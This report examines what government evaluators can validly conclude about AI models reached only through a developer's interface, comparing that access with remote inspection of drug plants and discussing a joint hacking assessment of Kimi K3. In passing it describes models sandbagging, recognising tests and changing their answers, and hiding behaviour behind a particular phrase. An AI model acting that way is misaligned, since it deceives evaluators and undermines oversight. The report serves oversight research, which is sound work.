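# What government evaluators can validly conclude about AI models they reach only through the developer's interface

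## Who tests AI models for governments, and what access they get

Governments test AI models chiefly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have an office concerned with this work. The models are mostly large language models, which read and write text and code, and the agents that companies build on them, which also operate other programs on their own. Private companies build the models, and an outside evaluator often has little more access than a customer, sending inputs to the company's servers and reading what comes back.

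An evaluator who reaches a model only through the developer's interface can validly draw some conclusions about it, because those conclusions require only a transcript. Others require access to the model itself, so that the evaluator can examine its internals and retrain it, and a few require someone at the company who can look at records and talk to staff.

### Weights, interfaces, safeguards and elicitation

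A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. For example, a toy model might price a flat by multiplying the floor area by 3,000 and the number of rooms by 10,000, then adding the results. Its weights are 3,000 and 10,000. Anyone who has them can run the model on any flat, see why it gave a particular price, or change the weights to get a different model. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and its reasons are much harder to work out from them, but anyone who has the weights can still run, inspect and retrain the model. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did for its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private.

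An *interface* (API) is a service that lets outsiders use a model without having a copy of it. Using a model this way is called *hosted access*. For example, a tester's program sends a file of source code with the question "where is the flaw?" and receives text in reply. Before replying, the developer's server may add its own instructions, filter the answer, or pass the question to a different version of the model. The tester sees only the reply, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

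*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate program, called a classifier, may recognise the subject and block the reply. Either way, a tester cannot tell from this result alone whether the model could have given the answer. A developer can avoid this problem by giving testers a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals, and by switching the classifiers off.

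*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. If a model finds a certain software flaw in 3 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will almost certainly see it fail. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Better prompts, a debugger for the model to use and further training on similar problems can also raise the score, though further training requires either the model's weights or a special service from the developer.

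### The government evaluators

The American body has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

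That last change followed new wording across the federal government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) was modified the next day, and the name CAISSI was in use by 12 October, the date of Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order probably caused the renaming, though this is inferred from the dates. The new term changes little of substance. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI and leaves documents already issued unchanged, so the centre's older evaluations still carry the name CAISI. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's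 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, and nothing in NIST's description gives it a right to demand anything from an American company. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

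The US centre is small and currently unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year and describes repeated changes of leadership. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and an acting director who also runs NIST has led the centre since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the earlier Reuters account, which relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will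 bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

According to the same story, the centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress asked why. The stop must have been partial or brief, because NIST's news list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in mid-August, and two documents under the new name. One is guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the other is a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Both documents are about method, and neither assesses an American developer's model.

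The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is slightly older and much better funded. The UK government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. ABC News reports that the American centre's budget is about an eighth of the institute's, which would put the institute's at roughly $80 million a year. Like the American centre, the institute depends on developers' consent. The two bodies have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested a model before its release, and NIST lists another joint exercise in 2026.

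The European AI Office, part of the European Commission since 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is the only one of the three with legal powers over model developers.

### The American framework of 2026

American testing now runs on two voluntary tracks. One is the centre's agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes five developers, and the renegotiation of earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. The new agreements provide for tests before release, assessments after it, and research. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Its public news list describes only a handful, and several of those, including DeepSeek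 V4 Pro and the two GLM models, cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so the public record is fullest for models the centre could test without the developer's interface.

The other track comes from the White House's executive order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It covers only hacking ability, and national security agencies run it. They had 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access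 for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

The administration finished the framework roughly on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported it as final on 4 August, some weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner wrote that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models. Conner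 calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration has since declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

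There are good reasons to keep hacking evaluations secret, since a published benchmark could end up in a model's training data, and a list of what models can attack would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents others from checking the evaluator's method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors between the developers and the deciding agencies. These centres already have the necessary clearances and facilities, and take no money from the companies whose models they would judge. The extra step would take time, which may be hard to fit into 30 days.

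In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do.

### Degrees of access

The June order does not define "access", which could mean a password to the developer's interface or a copy of the weights on a government machine. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to provide clearer terms by separating access to the model, information about it, and time, which people tend to confuse.

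*Model access* ranges from none before release to full access. Evaluators with no access before release can test only the commercial product, with its safeguards and its limits on the number of queries. With black-box access, they can query the model before release and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a one-word answer with a probability of one in a thousand, a black-box tester would have to ask about a thousand times to expect to see it once, while a grey-box tester can see its probability straight away. White-box access is full access, including the activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input), the gradients (how its output would shift if its weights shifted slightly) and the ability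 to retrain the model.

*Information* includes what the developer trained the model on, how it deploys the model, what it found in its own tests and how the safeguards work. *Time* has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. Even well-known evaluators have had short periods. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the private laboratory Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

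From these they build three access levels, and match each to one of the standards that the European code mentions.

| Level | Model access | Information | Where Charnock and colleagues think it may suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates; new models of low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
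| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability; cases where the decision to release hangs on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The match with the code is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Each level also combines model access, information and time, so a real arrangement may not fit any of them. An evaluator could have access only to a model's outputs but see the developer's full internal test results, or have the weights of a Chinese model but know almost nothing about its training data. The June order's 30 calendar days are about 21 working days, at the long end of the range for time, but the order doesn't specify whether the government gets outputs or internals, so nobody can assign it a level.

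Black-box access can also mean more than access to the public product. A developer can let testers query a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, and Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box because the testers still see only outputs. Testers learn far more about what the model can do this way than they would from the version on sale. An interface can provide more than outputs. Under what researchers call structured access, a developer runs grey-box or even white-box tools on its own servers at the evaluator's request and returns the results without handing over the weights. In most testing so far, the interface has provided little besides text.

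Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to someone who analyses enough of them. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its classifiers learns how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge could leak. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and escorted reading rooms, would contain most of these problems. They weigh the problems against the risk of false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability. They argue that deeper access makes false negatives rarer, and that more time and context also guard against overstating a risk.

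*On-site access* means presence at the developer, or an equivalent right to see its staff, systems, training records and internal use of the model. Even with a complete copy of the weights, an evaluator might not know what the developer's engineers do with the model before outsiders know it exists.

### A regulator with the same problem

Drug regulators have long had to judge work done on other people's premises, often on another continent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medicines for the American market to see whether they follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for drug plants. It classifies each inspection in one of three ways. "No action indicated" means that inspectors found nothing objectionable, or nothing that requires further steps. "Voluntary action indicated" means that they found faults the agency leaves the plant to correct. "Official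 action indicated" means that the faults are serious enough for the agency to act, such as by sending a warning letter, which is a formal notice of violations, or issuing an import alert, which lets border staff detain the plant's products. Instead of visiting, the FDA can demand a plant's records under section 704(a)(4) of the drug law, hold a remote interactive evaluation by live video, calls and screen sharing if the plant agrees, or rely on an inspection report from a foreign agency it trusts.

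### What a claim is

Evaluators produce claims, and each claim needs a scope and a level of confidence. "The model is safe" has neither, so no evidence could settle it. An invented example of a better claim is "The version that the developer served on 3 March, with its refusals removed, wrote working attacks for 4 of 20 known software flaws, in at most 50 attempts each." This specifies the version, the state of the safeguards, the tasks and the effort, and testers who have the transcripts can be nearly certain of it. On the same evidence, they should be much less confident that "the model can attack no more than a fifth of the flaws in common software," because that claim also covers other flaws, other prompts, larger budgets and later versions, none of which they tested. Much of the disagreement over what testing through an interface can show comes from people who have the same transcripts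 in mind but are considering claims of different scope.

Government evaluators make, or governments want from them, claims of several kinds:

- that a model can do something, or has shown some behaviour or flaw (an *existence claim*), such as "it found this vulnerability and exploited it";
- that a model lacks an ability, behaviour or flaw, or stays below a stated level (an *absence claim*), such as "it gives a novice no real help towards a biological weapon";
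- that the model the evaluators tested is the one the public, or the developer's own staff, will use;
- that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which includes the claim that it did not deliberately underperform on the test (*sandbagging*);
- that something is true of a model because the developer's records, or another government's report, support it.

For any claim on this list, the scope the evidence can support depends on the form of access. Evaluators can support some versions of the claim with outputs alone, but they need the weights for others and a person at the developer for still others.

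## What a remote inspection of a drug plant proves, and how far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA's remote method most like hosted access is the remote interactive evaluation, which uses live video and shared screens. The agency has rarely used it. *Drug Safety* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts nine such evaluations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, all of foreign plants. The FDA carried out 1,065 in-person inspections in fiscal year 2023 alone.

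### Inspection by live video

FDA officials told GAO that investigators cannot be sure they have a complete view, because the plant controls the camera. At the time of the audit, the agency also had no power to make a plant take part. The FDA can take action against a plant if staff stop a visiting investigator from photographing a machine, but not if they decline to turn the camera towards the same machine during a video tour. In three successive budget requests, the FDA asked for the power to require these evaluations.

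In all nine evaluations, the FDA was reviewing an application for a licence or for emergency use, so the plants had a reason to cooperate. A plant that already sells an approved product and has a fault to hide has much less reason to. The nine cases are therefore weak evidence of how the method would work on a reluctant plant.

Thick walls and machinery also weakened the Wi-Fi signal, and staff in the United States had to work in the middle of the night to match Asian working hours. Of the seven foreign regulators that GAO consulted, six tried video evaluations during the pandemic and cut back once their inspectors could travel again. Two complained that they could not observe gestures and other signs of nervousness.

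GAO also interviewed ten current and former FDA investigators. All ten preferred visits to remote assessments except in limited circumstances, such as an application from a plant with a good record. The auditors acknowledge that these views can't be generalised to the whole workforce, and investigators might simply favour the method they know. But they also had a personal reason to prefer remote assessments, which take about as long as visits and spare them the travel that FDA officials named as the main reason investigators leave the job. Their preference for visits is decent evidence that experienced inspectors believe they miss things by video, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

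### Studies that compare remote and on-site work

To measure what video inspections miss, regulators would have to compare the faults found by two teams that inspected the same plants independently, one in person and one by video. No such controlled comparison appears to exist for drug plants.

A pilot by the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities came closest in form to a comparison of remote and on-site inspection. ICMRA (2025) reports on three "hybrid" inspections of two plants, in which one country's inspectors visited while another's joined by video. At a Roche plant, for example, the Swiss regulator was on site and the FDA took part remotely. The two teams discussed what they saw and agreed on one list of faults. This suited the pilot's purpose, which was to spare plants from repeated inspections by different countries, but the two methods can't be compared because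 nobody recorded what the remote team would have found by itself.

The coalition judged the pilot mainly from 16 questionnaires that participants filled in. It counts 13 of its 16 targets as fully met, though its table marks only 12 that way. The targets cover areas such as communication, workload and timing, and none measures missed faults.

The participants' comments are more informative than the score. Japan's regulator, which observed one inspection remotely, could not make out the layout of the room where workers filled the containers, because nobody took a camera into it. It added that remote participants rely heavily on trust in the lead authority. Another inspector had the most difficulty using video to judge aseptic processing, which means handling sterile drugs so that no microbes get in. Faults in this work can be deadly. GAO describes an outbreak of resistant infections from contaminated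 eye drops that led to deaths and loss of sight. FDA inspectors later found that the plant had not followed its procedures against microbial contamination. Video inspection is therefore weakest in sterile rooms, where a fault would do the most harm, because the rules that keep germs out also make it hard to bring in a camera.

The coalition extended the pilot to the end of 2025. Its summary of a public workshop that September (ICMRA, 2025) lists fewer inspections and better-aligned findings among the benefits, and time zones and computer systems among the difficulties. It includes no figures on detection.

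For *Evaluation of a Pilot*, Baker, Cathey and Auclair (2023) staged a one-day mock inspection of a generic-drug plant in Ohio. Two of them, both former FDA investigators, took turns wearing a headset that broadcast what they saw. Inspectors from several African regulators and the World Health Organization watched remotely, asked questions and told the wearer where to look. Five of the six observers answered a survey, and three of the five found the headset useful. The picture was clear over strong Wi-Fi but poor over a mobile hotspot. Documents were hard to review through the headset, which is a serious drawback because inspectors often detect unreliable data in the records. The study had no control group and did not compare the observers' findings with those of the people in the building.

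Several of these observers had previously joined virtual audits in which a company employee held the camera, and they preferred having a regulator hold it. The headset put a regulator in control of the camera, but the observers still had to watch from a distance. An AI evaluator who works through a developer's interface is handicapped by both distance and loss of control.

The wider literature offers little more evidence. *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections* (Al Azawei, Loughrey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 sources, including 14 academic papers. It graded the quality of 13 of these papers and rated seven as low. The review covers how companies and inspectors manage inspections, so it cannot establish whether remote inspections find as many problems as on-site ones. Regulators have had to rely on their own judgement. In December 2021, a working group of the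 same international coalition concluded that remote inspections are no substitute for visits, especially when inspectors need detailed observations, according to Pink Sheet's *ICMRA Review Finds Remote Alternatives Could Complement Onsite Inspections, Not Replace Them*.

#### Evidence from clinical trials

Clinical trials provide better measurements. A large trial treats patients at many hospitals, called sites, and its organisers must check that each site obtains proper consent, follows the protocol and reports side effects. They can send monitors to read patients' files on site, or they can use central monitoring, which *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (2025), following the FDA, defines as evaluation by the organisers' staff from somewhere other than the site.

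*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test, a study called TEMPER that ran within three cancer trials. Central staff flagged sites whose data had crossed preset warning thresholds. The researchers matched each flagged site with one in the same trial that had raised no such concern, and monitors visited both within four weeks of each other. If the central checks worked well, the monitors should have found serious problems mostly at the flagged sites.

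The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reports that visits found at least one serious problem at 37 of 42 sites that central checks had flagged, and at 34 of 42 that had passed. The central checks thus had a sensitivity of 37 out of 71, or 52 per cent. Even that figure makes the checks look better than they were, because half of the visited sites were flagged by design, and flagging half at random would also have caught about half of the sites with serious problems.

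Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, reviewed all 312 serious findings from TEMPER's 94 visits. In 162 cases, more than half, the site had failed to renew a patient's consent properly, for example by not doing it in time. A simple log, filled in by the site and sent to the organisers, could reveal such failures. The researchers concluded that feasible central processes could in theory prevent or detect 306 of the 312 findings, or 98 per cent. They call this a best case, and it rests on opinion. Three of the researchers proposed the processes, and 87 of the 450 trial staff and clinicians they invited rated whether these were feasible. Still, the result suggests that distance itself was less of an obstacle than the choice of which records to send to central staff.

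Cragg and colleagues concluded in their 2021 review that no method had yet sorted good sites from bad reliably enough to justify wider adoption. Some methods look more promising than others. In one trial that the review covers, statistical checks flagged five of the six sites where a regulator's inspectors found serious problems, a sensitivity of 83 per cent. But the inspectors had visited only 21 of the trial's 413 sites, so nobody knows how many bad sites the checks missed among the rest.

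*Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* (2021) compares remote monitoring at Beijing Cancer Hospital in 2020 with on-site monitoring in the same period of 2019. The remote monitors covered 1,318 participants and recorded significantly fewer problems with original records, consent, side effects and trial drugs than the on-site monitors, who covered 1,120. The rates of problems with data forms, other medication and biological samples were similar. The remote monitors may have missed faults visible only at the hospital, but the pandemic changed much else between the two years, so there may also have been fewer faults to find.

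ADAMON is the only randomised study in the group. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017) reports that monitoring adapted to each trial's risks did no worse than extensive visits. But the paper cautions that this does not show organisers can safely do without visits.

#### Two on-site teams also differ

Inspectors on site also miss things, although most of these studies treat their findings as the truth. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) compared what the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found at 49 places that both had inspected. These were 26 clinical investigators' sites and 23 trial sponsors or their contractors, and none was a drug plant. Among the sites where at least one agency found a given type of deficiency, the share where both found it ranged from 43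 per cent, for the handling of the study drug at investigators' sites, to 89 per cent, for trial management by sponsors.

Some of the gap comes from different rules, and the two agencies did not always read the same records. But each agency reported faults that the other did not. On the handling of the study drug, both reported faults at 10 investigators' sites, the EMA alone at 9 and the FDA alone at 4. The FDA's on-site inspectors therefore reported faults at 10 of the 19 sites where the EMA did, or 53 per cent. This is a generous measure of agreement, since it requires only that both agencies found some fault in the same category.

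Even within one agency, officials can read the same inspection differently. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* reports that the FDA's final classification was more serious than the recommended one for 60 clinical-trial inspections from 2017 to 2023, and milder for 39.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a plant that passed inspection is bad. Call a plant bad if it belongs in the FDA's worst class, "official action indicated", and let *p* be the share of plants that are bad. The inspection's sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that it flags a bad plant, and its specificity, *c*, is the chance that it passes a good one.

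A bad plant passes with probability 1 − *s*, so the share of all plants that are bad and pass is *p*(1 − *s*). The share that are good and pass is (1 − *p*)*c*. Among the plants that pass, the proportion of bad ones is therefore:

P(bad | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

Here *p* is 13 per cent, the share of FDA inspections that ended in the worst class in fiscal year 2019, according to GAO. The other numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for drug plants. They are a specificity of 95 per cent for both methods, and a sensitivity of 50 per cent for a remote inspection and 90 per cent for a visit.

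If 13 per cent of 2,000 plants are bad, there are 260 bad plants and 1,740 good ones. Either kind of inspection passes 1,653 of the good plants. A remote inspection with a sensitivity of 50 per cent also passes 130 bad plants, so about 7 per cent of the 1,783 plants that pass are bad. A visit with a sensitivity of 90 per cent passes only 26 bad plants, which lowers that share to about 1.5 per cent.

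| Share of bad plants before inspection | Chance of a bad plant after a clean result, assumed sensitivity 50% | Chance of a bad plant after a clean result, assumed sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 13% (FDA inspections, fiscal year 2019) | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| 30% (FDA inspections, fiscal year 2021) | 18.4% | 4.3% |

The starting share matters a great deal, and 13 per cent is a rough guide to it because the FDA does not inspect a random sample of plants. It chooses plants for routine inspection by risk and visits others because it already suspects a problem. In fiscal year 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine inspections, the share in the worst class was 30 per cent. Other regulators' figures are roughly similar to the 2019 figure. *Quality of medicines*, a study of foreign inspections by Brazil's regulator in 2015 and 2016, lists 6 of 39 inspections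 in India and 4 of 37 in the United States as unsatisfactory.

The figure is also circular, because 13 per cent is the share of plants that inspectors flagged, which may differ from the share that were bad. If visits have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, about 9 per cent of the inspected plants were bad, and the chance that a plant is bad falls to roughly 5 per cent after a clean remote result and 1 per cent after a clean visit. A clean remote result still leaves about five times as much risk as a clean visit because, under these assumptions, remote inspections miss five times as many bad plants.

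Even a sensitivity of 50 per cent may be too high an estimate for remote inspections. If video inspections classified plants only as accurately as TEMPER's central checks classified trial sites, with a sensitivity of 52 per cent and a specificity of 62 per cent, a clean result would lower the chance of a bad plant from 13 per cent to about 10 per cent.

If each remote inspection missed bad plants independently, regulators could make up for a weak test by repeating it, and two clean results in a row would bring the chance down to about 4 per cent. But if bad plants pass because their faults are in rooms where nobody can take a camera, they will pass the second time for the same reason, and repeating the inspection adds almost nothing.

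A bad result is much stronger evidence than a clean one. In the example, even the weaker inspection raises the chance that a flagged plant is bad from 13 to about 60 per cent. When the video plainly shows mould on a filling machine, the investigators don't need the formula, because they have recorded a fault regardless of what else the plant may have kept off camera.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

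Bayes' rule applies to any test, including a test of an AI model. Whether the drug regulators' experience also applies depends on how closely testing a model through an interface resembles inspecting a plant through a camera.

During a video inspection, a plant's staff control what the investigator sees, much as an AI developer controls what a tester receives through its interface. If the staff refuse to point the camera at a machine, the investigator knows she hasn't seen it. But if the developer's server filters a reply or switches models, the tester may not notice. This could happen without bad faith, through a wrong setting. The tester can, however, choose the exact inputs and try thousands of them, while the investigator can't operate the plant's machines remotely.

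AI evaluators have less legal power than drug regulators, at least in the United States and Britain. Video evaluations of drug plants are voluntary, but the FDA can still insist on a visit or withhold approval of a new drug. The American and British AI evaluators depend entirely on the developer's consent, so a developer that declines to show them something risks less than a drug manufacturer does.

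The FDA also tests samples of finished drugs, but GAO points out that this assesses the product and does not confirm that the plant follows manufacturing standards. A badly run plant can still produce a good tablet. Hosted access provides samples of a model's output, so as evidence it is more like this laboratory testing than a video tour.

How much remote access limits evaluators depends on the claim they are testing. If a model writes a working cyberattack, that proves it can, and the tester doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. But a model's outputs are very indirect evidence of what its training data contained or what the developer's own staff use it for, much as a tablet is poor evidence of how often workers clean the tablet press. Remote plant inspections are therefore a better guide to what AI testers miss about a developer's conduct than to what they miss about a model's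 abilities.

Tablets in a batch can differ, so if 1 per cent are contaminated, a laboratory that tests 20 has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of finding nothing wrong. Evaluators of AI models have an advantage here because copies of a model have the same weights, so what they learn from one copy applies to every other copy that the developer runs in the same way. However, the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters, and a developer can replace a model much faster than a company can rebuild a plant.

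Because AI models can be copied exactly, researchers could also run an experiment that drug regulators lack, since regulators can hardly contaminate a working plant to test their inspectors. Researchers could build a known flaw into a model, then give one team the interface and another team the weights. Neither team would disturb the other, and the researchers could count how often each team found the flaw. This would measure the sensitivity of each kind of access, although only for that kind of flaw in that kind of model.

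A model accepts almost any text, which gives evaluators far more to check than a drug plant gives inspectors. A plant has a limited number of rooms, and the FDA's routine inspections concentrate on six systems, including production, packaging and laboratory controls. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten pieces, so even a million tests cover practically none of them.

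Testing is still worthwhile because models usually treat similar inputs in similar ways, so each test gives some information about inputs that weren't tested. But tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, such as after one particular phrase. Asking another thousand ordinary questions would not reveal it, just as a regulator who repeats a video tour that skips the filling room learns nothing more about that room.

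A plant's staff can clean up for an inspection they expect, which is one reason the FDA has been trying out unannounced visits abroad. An AI model that recognises a test could also change its behaviour, whereas a tablet cannot improve because a chemist is examining it. Staff can mop the floor and tidy the records at short notice, but they can't rebuild a filling line in a week. A model could change its answers immediately and go back to its usual behaviour with the next question. If it did this consistently, every test it recognised would mislead evaluators in the same way, and running many of them would give false reassurance.

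FDA investigators compare a plant with written regulations. These vary between countries. The United States, for example, requires manufacturers to make penicillin in separate facilities and some other countries don't, so a plant with a foreign certificate may still fall short of American rules. But the investigator knows which rules apply, and the agency can use the same definition of a bad plant in thousands of cases. AI developers face no comparable body of rules. The nearest American equivalent, the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model", concerns only hacking. Two AI evaluators could therefore agree on what a transcript shows and still disagree about whether the model failed.

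This also leaves the Bayes calculation without its inputs. The 13 per cent figure comes from 1,671 inspections in one year, all using the same set of classes. The American AI centre has done far fewer assessments, and the models it tests can differ greatly from one year to the next. No one can yet state what share of models is "bad" in a sense that most evaluators would accept, or how often tests through an interface would miss a bad one. A clean result from such a test may lower the probability that a model is bad, but until both rates are known, evaluators have no sound way to quantify the remaining risk.

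## Claims that a model can do something

Evaluators need neither rate to show that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test computer once, it can break into that computer, however many of its other abilities the test would have missed. The danger is that testers record a success by mistake. In the drug-plant example, a bad result from the weaker inspection raised the chance of a bad plant only to about 60 per cent, because that inspection also flagged 5 per cent of good plants. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of good plants, a bad result would raise the chance to about 99 per cent, even if the inspection still missed half of the bad plants.

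Tests of hacking can come close to that standard because the evaluators own the target. Suppose they put a secret file on one of their own computers, ask the model to attack a flaw in that computer's browser, and run the code the model writes. If the code retrieves the file's contents, the attack worked. The developer controls the model but not the computer, so having the model's weights would not make this proof stronger.

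Other abilities are harder to verify. No evaluator can let a novice finish building a biological weapon, so tests in that field use harmless substitutes or written answers that experts grade. A success proves only that the model can do the substitute task, even if the evaluator has better access to the model.

### What one success covers

A success shows that the whole system the evaluators used, including its tools and any instructions the developer's server added, could do the task. A customer may get a different system the next day, so a careful evaluator reports the settings and the date with the claim.

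Within those limits, a success shows the least the model can do. Better prompts or a larger budget might reveal more, but they can't invalidate a success. The finding also applies for much longer if the developer publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer can withdraw or patch a hosted model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

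### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, which they updated on 12 August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They did not state how they reached the model, but they almost certainly had hosted access. They published four days before the weights were due, and AISI wrote that same month that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. The institutes also ran only "a selective set" of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", a limit that would hardly apply to a copy on their own machines.

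Moonshot itself probably hosted the model. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected major hosting platforms to begin offering it after the weights came out. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could have given the evaluators an early copy, but nothing in the assessment suggests this.

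The institutes did not explain why the hosting limited them. One plausible reason is secrecy. Whatever a tester sends to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, and government evaluators might not want a Chinese company to see their private tests. This would explain why they based their overall rating of Kimi K3 on a single public benchmark. But they also ran one of the British institute's own simulated networks, so secrecy can't have ruled out all of their own tests.

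#### What the evaluators tested

The public benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, the model receives a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and has to exploit it. The benchmark measures how far the model gets through a series of stages. In the early stages, the model has to reach the faulty code and crash the program. It then has to read and write memory that should be off limits, and take control of what the program does next. At the last stage, it can run any code on the target.

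The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker who already has some access to it must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes).

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
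| Flaws for which the model could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the other figures come from the assessment. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest model with public weights, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

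Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent supports claims such as that the model could crash the program or get at protected memory in some of the tasks. It does not mean that the model built complete attacks for a third of the flaws, because the model never reached the last stage. The zero in the table is a different kind of evidence because it depends on how hard the testers tried.

#### What one success in ten means

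The completed network attack proves that Kimi K3, as the host served it that July, could carry out all 32 steps without human help. But one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of how often it would do so. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

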